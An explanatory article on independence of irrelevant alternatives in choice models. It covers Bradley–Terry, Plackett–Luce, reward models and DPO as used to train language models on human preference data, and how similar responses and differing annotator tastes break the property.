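# Independence of irrelevant alternatives and its failures in language model preference data

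## Preference data and the choice models fitted to it

A statistical model of choice satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. IIA matters for language models because developers train them partly on people's choices among sampled answers, and usually fit this data with choice models that satisfy IIA.

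A language model produces text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Right after pretraining on a large body of text, it tends to continue a document even when the user wants an answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and eventually the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on judgments about which of several answers is better. Making these judgments is far easier than writing good answers.

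### How preference data is made

Each record starts with a prompt. Developers sample two or more responses to it, often from a recent version of the model they are training, and show them together to an annotator. These responses form the choice set. The annotator may be a paid worker, a chatbot user mid-conversation, or another language model with written instructions for judging. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator prefers the apology, and the record keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

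Feedback comes in three formats. Most often, annotators compare two responses. They can also pick the best of several, as users of the image generator Midjourney do when they select one picture from a handful, or rank all the responses or only the top few. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) represent a single choice as a set of responses of any size and the one chosen from it, so a comparison of two responses is the smallest case.

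Many interfaces record how strongly an annotator prefers a response, as well as which one they prefer. A common one uses a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Llama 2's developers included the strength in their training loss as a margin, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

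The chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, so an annotator who sees two wrong answers can still supply a usable label. Every label is therefore relative to a choice set, but developers want to use the labels to give each response a score that does not depend on that set.

### Random utility and the logit model

Annotators disagree with one another, and the same annotator may choose differently on another day, so a plain ordering of the responses cannot describe the data. Random utility models split the value of each response into a fixed part and a random part. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

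$$U(y) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon(y).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, which is the same for everybody, and $\varepsilon$ varies from one annotator or occasion to the next. The annotator chooses the response with the highest total. The idea is much older than language models. Zeng and colleagues recount that researchers first used discrete choice models to describe how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and choose how to travel through a city.

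What the model predicts depends on the distribution of the random parts. The usual assumption gives every response its own independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that $y$ has the highest total in a choice set $S$ is then

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp r(x,y')}.$$

This is the logit model. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a general appeal, each diner's own taste adds a random amount to it, and the formula gives the share of diners who choose each dish. Other assumptions about the random amounts lead to other models, such as the probit model when they are jointly normal.

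Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0, whose exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. An annotator who sees all three picks A with probability 6/10, B with 3/10 and C with 1/10.

With only two responses on offer, the logit model goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator turns it into

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

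In the example, A beats B with probability 6/9, or two times in three, and beats C with probability 6/7.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings by using it over and over. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what is left, and goes on until the list is complete:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}.$$

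The ranking A, B, C has probability 6/10 × 3/4 × 1 = 0.45. The reverse ranking has probability 1/10 × 3/9 × 1 ≈ 0.03.

Adding the same constant to all three rewards multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so these probabilities do not change. Choices can therefore reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

### From choices to a reward model

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, that reads one prompt and one response and puts out one number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the network weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. For pairs this amounts to minimising the average of

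$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose 300 annotators compare A with B and 200 of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 2/3$, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If all 300 had chosen A, a larger gap would always fit better, so no finite gap would be best. Real datasets seldom contain hundreds of judgments on one pair. The network instead generalizes across prompts, and developers commonly train for only one epoch to avoid overfitting.

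The same method applies to the other two formats. For a pick among several responses, the loss is the negative logarithm of the logit probability of the response the annotator picked. For a ranking, it is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce product, a loss used in developing the early open model Starling. In each case the network scores each response separately, and the choice set enters only through the sum in the denominator.

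### From the reward model to the policy

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers tune it to produce responses with high reward, but they charge a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

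The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

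This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the reference model produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.2 × 6, 0.3 × 3 and 0.5 × 1, and after division by their sum the new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. With $\beta = 0.5$ the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1, and A alone takes 0.69. As the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on whichever response has the highest reward, so an error about which response that is costs more than an error in the size of the gaps.

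For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. Developers therefore approach the solution step by step with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

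$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the pairwise loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

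Every term in it is easy to compute, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is $\log(0.46/0.2) \approx 0.84$ for A and $\log(0.35/0.3) \approx 0.14$ for B. The two differ by about 0.69, the same gap as before, which is consistent with the algebra.

DPO changes where the reward is stored but keeps the assumption about how people choose. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the log-ratio can represent any reward that a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model can use, up to a constant that does not affect choices. They also derived a Plackett–Luce version for rankings, which Lambert describes as far less used in practice. Training does not follow the exact solution closely. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO often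 lowers the probability of both, but lowers that of the rejected response more.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, observe that most training methods still accept only pairwise preferences, so researchers who have richer feedback usually reduce it to pairs. Some turn a ranking of $K$ responses into all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Others score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest.

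Often no person has compared the two responses in a pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes running DPO on the open model of that name, partly with pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged additional pairs. The recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also includes DPO, on responses sorted by whether they reached the correct outcome. Such recipes still use the logit formula as a convenient loss, but it is hard to interpret the formula there as a description of anyone's choices.

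Separate reward models also remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a policy trained against an open Bradley–Terry reward model, and warns that the model's scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better response. NVIDIA's Nemotron team has moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in writing about the responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several recent studies in which these generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, but Lambert finds that they tend to trail ordinary reward models on the standard benchmarks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair of responses that the policy samples for a prompt, and the results are combined into rewards. A response's reward can therefore depend on the other sampled responses, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

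In these recipes, preference training is one of several stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places it after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and uses it to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

Choices among more than two responses are rarer, at least in public. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four responses to each prompt, mainly to study the values behind the rankings. Tang and Feng trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters directly on choices of the best response or the top few, using a logit model and a model based on distances between rankings. They report better results than with pairwise methods. Little is known about the preference data that large companies collect. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both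 fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered it.

In the worked example, the odds of A over B are two to one whether or not the annotator also sees C, because the logit formula keeps those odds fixed. If real annotators' odds shift with the other responses on the screen, for instance when one is almost a copy of B, what rewards does the fit produce? Does a policy trained on those rewards still give people the answers that most of them prefer?

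## Why a logit model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the worked example, any other rewards would also have given A and B fixed odds, because the property comes from the logit formula itself. A choice model with probabilities $P(y \mid S)$ satisfies IIA if, for any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and any two choice sets $S$ and $T$ that contain both,

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid S)}{P(y_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(y_1 \mid T)}{P(y_2 \mid T)}.$$

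In a logit model the two probabilities on the left have the same denominator, the sum of exponentials over $S$. It cancels:

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid S)}{P(y_2 \mid S)} = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_2)} = \exp\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the ratio is the same in $T$. Adding a response to a logit choice set therefore lowers the probability of every existing response by the same fraction, even if the new response resembles one of them more than the others. For example, when C is added to A and B, A's probability falls from 6/9 to 6/10 and B's from 3/9 to 3/10, a reduction of one tenth for each.

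The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a slightly different form of the property in 1959. Luce's choice axiom requires that people choose from a large set as if they first settled on a smaller group and then picked from that group as they would if it were the full set. In the example, the probability of choosing A or B is 0.9, and A wins two thirds of the time against B alone, so the probability of choosing A from the full set is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that this axiom and IIA are equivalent as long as every response has a positive probability.

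### Luce's converse

Luce also proved the other direction. If all choice probabilities are positive and satisfy IIA, then there are values that reproduce them through the logit formula. The proof is short. Let $v(y)$ be the probability of $y$ when every response is on offer. By IIA, the odds between any two responses in a smaller set $S$ are still $v(y_1)/v(y_2)$. The probabilities in $S$ have to add up to one, and only one set of numbers has these ratios and this sum:

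$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{v(y)}{\sum_{y' \in S} v(y')}.$$

Setting $r = \log v$ turns this into the logit model. The values are unique up to a common factor, which corresponds to adding a constant to all rewards. The probabilities must be positive because the odds against a response that nobody picks are undefined.

The logit model and IIA are therefore the same assumption about choices. If annotators' odds of choosing one response over another shift with the choice set, no assignment of rewards can make a logit model fit their choices.

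### Independent Gumbel noise

Luce reasoned about probabilities without using random utility. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits Jacob Marschak with showing that Luce's axiom is consistent with utility maximization, and A. Marley with finding a distribution for the random part of utility that produces the logit formula. That distribution is the Gumbel, which older papers call the double exponential or the Weibull.

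Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that also shows where IIA comes from. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time $W$, the kind of waiting time that has no memory of how long one has already waited. The annotator picks the response with the highest $\log v(y) - \log W(y)$, which is the one with the lowest $W(y)/v(y)$. Dividing by $v(y)$ makes the waiting time shorter on average, so the choice works like a race between alarm clocks that ring at rates 6, 3 and 1. The probability that the clock of $y$ rings first is

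$$\int_0^\infty v(y)\,e^{-v(y)t} \prod_{y' \neq y} e^{-v(y')t}\,dt = \frac{v(y)}{\sum_{y' \in S} v(y')}.$$

At every moment before the first ring, clock A is twice as likely as clock B to ring next. Adding clock C tends to make the first ring come sooner, but it doesn't change that ratio.

The logit model also assumes that the random parts of different responses' utilities are independent. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) points out that the random part can represent either one person whose judgment varies or a population of people with fixed but different tastes, and that the two readings are formally equivalent. On the second reading, independence is a strong assumption. It implies that an annotator who likes response B more than most people do, perhaps because it is brief, is no more likely than anyone else to favour another brief response.

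Independent noise alone does not produce IIA. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model with normal noise, and independent normal noise violates IIA. Yellott asked which distributions give exactly Luce's rule when each option's noise is an independent draw from the same distribution. For choices between two options, any distribution gives Luce's rule if the difference between two draws is logistic. The Gumbel has this property, and so do other distributions, although the formula for the known example fills at least a page. When the experiment also includes choices among three options, only the Gumbel gives Luce's rule.

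The theorem does not cover dependent noise. If an annotator in a generous mood adds the same random amount to every response's utility, the utilities become correlated, but the same response still ranks highest, so the choices do not change. Only correlations that differ from one pair of responses to another can break independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Why a larger reward network keeps the property

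Even a reward model with billions of parameters cannot avoid IIA, because it reads one prompt and one response at a time. Each response therefore gets the same score in every choice set, and the odds between two responses are still the exponential of the difference between their scores. Extra parameters let the reward depend on the text of a response in more complicated ways, but they give the network no information about the other responses in the choice set. The same is true of DPO, where the log-ratio that serves as the reward also comes from a single response.

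Loosening the property requires a score that depends on the choice set. In 1977, Daniel McFadden and colleagues proposed the most general version, the universal logit model, which replaces $r(x,y)$ with a utility $u(y,S)$. As *DeepHalo* (2026) explains, this model can reproduce any positive choice probabilities, because one can set $u(y,S)$ to the logarithm of the probability of $y$ in $S$. But it needs many more parameters. By the formulas in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), an ordinary logit model needs 9 parameters for ten options, while a universal one needs 4,097. The same paper proposes a compromise that needs 89, in which each option can raise or lower the utility of each other option.

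Changing the noise distribution while keeping one score per response only partly relaxes the restriction. With independent normal noise, adding C slightly changes the odds between A and B. But every model whose probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' average values still satisfies a weaker restriction called order independence, a result McFadden credits to the psychologist Amos Tversky. If annotators pick A more often than B in one choice set, they must do so in every other set that contains both, and A must also do better than B against any third response. Similarity between responses can also break this ordering, so McFadden concludes that a useful extension has to take similarity into account.

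### What pair data can test

Most preference data consists of pairs, and for pairs IIA is an empty condition. The only two-response choice set that contains both A and B is the pair itself, so there is no second set in which to compare the odds. The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless restricts pair data, through a condition that Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965. Write $P(a \text{ over } b)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The product rule is

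$$P(a \text{ over } b)\,P(b \text{ over } c)\,P(c \text{ over } a) = P(b \text{ over } a)\,P(c \text{ over } b)\,P(a \text{ over } c).$$

The rule holds in the model because the odds are ratios of values, and multiplying $v(a)/v(b)$, $v(b)/v(c)$ and $v(c)/v(a)$ gives one. Conversely, if the shares for all pairs are positive and satisfy the rule, some set of rewards fits them exactly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm interpret the rule in terms of cycles. People may sometimes prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, but no more often than they show the reverse cycle, preferring $a$ to $c$, $c$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$.

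Two shares therefore determine the third. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and 70% prefer $b$ to $c$. Each preference has odds of 7 to 3, so the odds of $a$ over $c$ are 49 to 9, and the model predicts that 49/58, or about 84.5%, prefer $a$ to $c$. Both sides of the product rule then equal about 0.076. If only 70% preferred $a$ to $c$, the two sides would be 0.147 and 0.063, so no rewards could fit all three shares.

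Data that pass this test are still weak evidence for the logit model. By the corresponding formulas in Yellott's paper, the same two 70% preferences imply an 85.3% preference for $a$ over $c$ if the noise is normal, and 82% if it is exponential. Distinguishing the logit model's 84.5% from 85.3% would take a great many judgments. With 8,000 annotators comparing $a$ with $c$, the standard error is still about half the gap.

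The product rule also does not determine how people choose among three options. In an example of McFadden's, people split evenly when offered any two of a pony and two nearly identical bicycles. The product rule holds exactly, but when all three are on offer, the pony keeps half the choices, while the logit model predicts a third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

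Many datasets can't be used to test even the product rule, because it requires a closed cycle of comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that a response typically takes part in only one comparison. The Bradley–Terry model can then match any share of annotators preferring one response, provided it is strictly between 0 and 1, by adjusting a single reward gap. Chatbot leaderboards have plenty of cycles. The one that Sun and colleagues describe includes more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. Reward models for individual responses rely instead on the network to carry information from one prompt to another. If such a model predicts badly, the fit alone does not show whether the cause is the network or the choice model.

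Comparing every response with one common reference does not create a cycle either. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that no data from such a design can contradict Luce's rule, and they extend the product rule to choice sets of any size. Suppose some annotators choose among A, B and C, and others compare each of the three with a fourth response, D. The pairs do not form a cycle, and no two responses appear together in more than one set. The data can still contradict the logit model, which implies that if A does better than B against D, A must also be picked more often than B in the three-way choice.

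### Forced predictions near 0 and 1

The product rule makes predictions about comparisons that nobody has made, and some of these predictions are fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study a Bradley–Terry model that has learned how often $a$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $b$, and has to predict how often $a$ beats $b$:

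$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\big(1-P(a \text{ over } c)\big)\big(1-P(c \text{ over } b)\big)}{P(a \text{ over } c)\,P(c \text{ over } b)}}.$$

Let $a$ beat $c$ 99% of the time and $c$ beat $b$ only 2% of the time, so that $a$ and $b$ are both far better than $c$. The formula gives $a$ a 67% chance against $b$. Now suppose two training runs miss the 99% slightly in opposite directions. A run that learns 99.99% predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 99.5% of the time, and a run that learns 98.01% predicts an even split. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the first run, which does not match their own formula.)

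This happens because the model adds log-odds, and near 0 or 1 a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds. Raising a probability from 98.01% to 99.99% raises its log-odds from 3.9 to 9.2. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the effect can be arbitrarily large in any model that turns score differences into probabilities through a smooth, symmetric, increasing curve, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would not remove it. They also show that in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted $P(a \text{ over } b)$ can move more than ten times as fast as $P(a \text{ over } c)$ only if $c$ beats $b$ less than 1/11 of the time and $a$ almost always beats $c$, or $c$ beats $b$ more than 10/11 of the time and $a$ almost always loses to $c$.

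The first case arises when two good responses have each been compared only with a very poor one. Pairing a large model's answer with a tiny model's, as in some of the pairs used for Olmo 3, moves the shares towards this case. Sun and colleagues derive error bounds that also favour comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

To test whether trained language models show the same sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the first preference in the chain at 99%, varied the second from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and left out the comparison between the first and last animals in the chain. They then asked each trained model questions about the animals 200 times. The models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of these swings fell outside the region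 where sensitivity is predicted, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization. The experiment therefore supports the general warning about sensitivity more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

They also prove that the sensitive region is smaller for Plackett–Luce models of three or more responses, and suggest collecting longer rankings. The comparison is loose, though, because the probability of a complete ranking is a different quantity from the probability that one response beats another.

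### When only the order of rewards matters

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities. If developers only want to find the best response, any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough, because it puts the responses in the same order. They propose training an ordinary classifier on individual responses to predict whether annotators chose each one, and using the classifier's score as the reward. They compared this approach with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs with six base language models, and report that it is a workable alternative.

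The argument is sound when developers sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. It is weaker for training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. Doubling every reward in the worked example leaves the order unchanged but, like halving $\beta$, raises the probability of A under the trained policy from 0.46 to 0.69. The classifier also gives each response a single score, so it still can't represent an order that changes with the choice set.

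### Luce, Arrow and clones

Two other properties are easy to confuse with Luce's IIA. One is independence of clones, from voting theory. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, and the property requires that adding a clone of one candidate neither helps nor hurts the rest. The natural equivalent for choices among responses is that adding a copy of B should split B's share and leave A's share unchanged.

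Under Luce's IIA, adding a copy of B lowers A's share of the choices. In the example, A gets 2/3 of the choices against B. When a copy of B is added, the logit values are 6, 3 and 3, and A drops to 1/2. For A to keep its 2/3, B and its copy would have to get 1/6 each, which would change the odds of A over B from 2:1 to 4:1, so no choice model can keep both A's share and those odds fixed. Copying leaves each option's total probability unchanged only when every option is copied the same number of times. Yellott gives the example of a person choosing among coffee, tea and milk, and then among several identical cups of each. If every drink has the same number of cups, Luce's rule gives coffee the same total probability as before. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this.

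The other property is the economist Kenneth Arrow's IIA, which concerns how a group combines its members' rankings. It requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each member ranks A against B. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method that turns every possible collection of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy this condition, follow unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator all at once. Arrow's condition restricts the method of aggregation, not how any one person chooses from different sets.

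Papers can seem to contradict each other about IIA because training on human feedback involves both a model of choice and a method of aggregation. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues treat IIA as an assumption of the models that developers fit to annotators' choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports that RLHF violates IIA, based on a simulation in which adding a third option reversed the trained policy's choice between the first two. Both claims can be true because the first is about Luce's property and the second is about how different people's preferences are aggregated.

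A model that satisfies Luce's IIA can violate Arrow's. Suppose 50% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and A and C tie. If each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B above A by about 0.28, because B wins more comparisons in total. If the 40% then change their ranking to B, A, C, no one's preference between A and B has changed, but A now wins 90% of its comparisons with C, and the fitted rewards put A above B by about 0.34. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the fitted order is that of the Borda count, a voting method that scores candidates by their positions in the rankings.

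This reversal depends on the Bradley–Terry model being wrong about the annotators. The product rule fails in the first set of rankings, where its two sides are 0.27 and 0.02. If the shares had obeyed the rule both before and after the change, the fitted gap between A and B would have stayed at the log-odds of their own comparison, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of A, however opinions about C changed.

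## How similar responses break the property

A year after Luce published the choice axiom, the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book and described a case in which the axiom gives an absurd answer. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) recounts the example, in which a listener chooses among a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. A listener who is torn between Debussy and Beethoven has no reason to pick Debussy less often because a second conductor is available. Under IIA, however, adding the second version of the symphony must reduce the probabilities of choosing Debussy and the first version by the same proportion.

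McFadden's example of a pony and two bicycles is now better known in a version with a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the town adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The car's share should stay at 1/2 and each bus should get 1/4, but the logit model gives each option 1/3. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus when the red one is added.

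Xu and colleagues give a version with text. The responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet, and people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats. In the logit model, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3. With real people it would stay at 1/2, because dog lovers would still choose "dog" and cat lovers would divide between the other two words. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text can't satisfy IIA, because any response has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Even a short answer has far more paraphrases than a town has buses, and a policy that samples several responses to one prompt may well produce some of them.

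### Degrees of similarity

Most responses to the same prompt fall between identical and unrelated. A random utility model with normal noise covers these cases. Suppose the utilities of the three pet answers have the same mean and variance, and that the utility of "dog" is independent of the other two, which have correlation $\rho$ with each other.

"Dog" wins if $U(\text{dog}) - U(\text{cat})$ and $U(\text{dog}) - U(\text{feline})$ are both positive. If each utility has variance 1, each difference has variance 2. The covariance of the differences is $1+\rho$, where the 1 comes from $U(\text{dog})$, which appears in both. Their correlation is therefore $(1+\rho)/2$. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $1/4 + \arcsin(c)/(2\pi)$, so

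$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

| Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | Share of "dog" | Odds of "dog" over "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.290 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

The logit model predicts odds of 1 in every row. As with the pony and the bicycles, pairwise comparisons would not reveal the problem, because each one splits evenly.

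The probability of choosing "dog" is halfway between 1/3 and 1/2 when the utilities of "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of about 0.73, so moderately similar responses already cause a sizeable violation. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the probability is 0.484 rather than 1/2. As long as the two utilities differ at all, the higher one is slightly higher on average than either one alone, which is enough to win some close contests with "dog".

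The first row shows that IIA can also fail in the other direction. If people who like one response tend to dislike the other, as might happen with a sarcastic answer and a solemn one, the two together reduce the probability of choosing "dog" by more than the logit model predicts.

### Shared features and different tastes

Utilities become correlated when responses share features and annotators disagree about how much those features are worth. McFadden describes a model that combines the two:

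$$U(y) = \sum_k a_k z_k(y) + \varepsilon(y).$$

Here $z_k(y)$ measures a feature of the response, such as its length or its formality, and $a_k$ is the weight an annotator puts on that feature. The weights vary across the population, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each response. If the weights vary independently of one another, the covariance between the utilities of two different responses is

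$$\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(a_k)\, z_k(y)\, z_k(y').$$

A feature contributes to this sum only if both responses have it and annotators differ in how they value it. If all annotators valued brevity equally, it would be part of the fixed reward.

Suppose "cat" and "feline" share one feature, naming a cat, with $z = 1$ for both. If the taste weight on that feature has variance $\tau^2$ and the separate noise in each response's utility has variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between their utilities is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance in tastes is nine times the variance in noise. As McFadden explains, choices between very different options then depend largely on tastes, while choices between similar ones depend on noise.

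Disagreements about facts have the same effect as disagreements about style. If two responses give the same date for a battle, an annotator who believes the date is wrong will mark down both.

Differences in taste can make a population violate IIA even when each of its members satisfies it. Suppose half of the annotators are dog lovers, who choose by a logit model with values 9, 1 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "feline", and the other half are cat lovers, with values 1, 9 and 9. Adding "feline" doesn't change the odds of "dog" over "cat" within either group, which are nine to one for dog lovers and one to nine for cat lovers. When "dog" and "cat" are the only options, 90% of the dog lovers and 10% of the cat lovers pick "dog", or 50% overall. When "feline" is added, "dog" gets 9/11 of the dog lovers and 1/19 of the cat lovers, or 43.5% overall, and "cat" gets 28.2%. The population's odds of "dog"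 over "cat" therefore rise from 1 to 1.54.

This happens because "feline" takes 47% of the cat lovers' choices but only 9% of the dog lovers', and most of the votes for "dog" come from dog lovers. With values of 99 instead of 9, "dog" would keep 49.3%. In the limit, as these values grow, each group cares only about which side a response is on. Xu and colleagues give the example of conservative and liberal readers of political commentary who have no preference among pieces that match their views. Adding another liberal piece divides the liberal vote further but doesn't change the conservative vote.

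The property can fail even when individual choices aren't random. In the 2017 talk *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins describes three types of user with fixed preferences among three items. Half of the users like B best, a quarter rank A first and C second, and the last quarter rank C first and A second. If only A and B are available, each gets half of the users. When C is added, B still has half but A has only a quarter, so the odds of B over A double. This can happen even if A and C don't look alike, as long as they appeal to the same people.

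### Elimination by aspects

Tversky used the term similarity effect for the general pattern in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles. In 1972 he also proposed elimination by aspects, a process that would produce this effect. Each option has a set of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share can be ignored, because they eliminate nothing.

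To apply this to the pets, let the aspects of each answer have a total weight of 1. "Cat" and "feline" share an aspect of weight $\theta$, namely that they mean a cat, and each has a remaining weight of $1-\theta$ for its own wording. The distinct aspects in the choice set then weigh $1 + \theta + 2(1-\theta) = 3-\theta$ in total. "Dog" wins only if its own aspect comes up first, so

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{3-\theta}.$$

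This is 1/3 if the two cat answers share nothing, 0.4 if they share half of their weight and 1/2 if they share all of it. In all three cases, the choice between any two of the answers is even, as it is with correlated normal utilities. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the process follows from random utility if the aspects themselves have independent random utilities with extreme value distributions, the family that includes the Gumbel. The logit model and its extension to rankings are special cases of the process.

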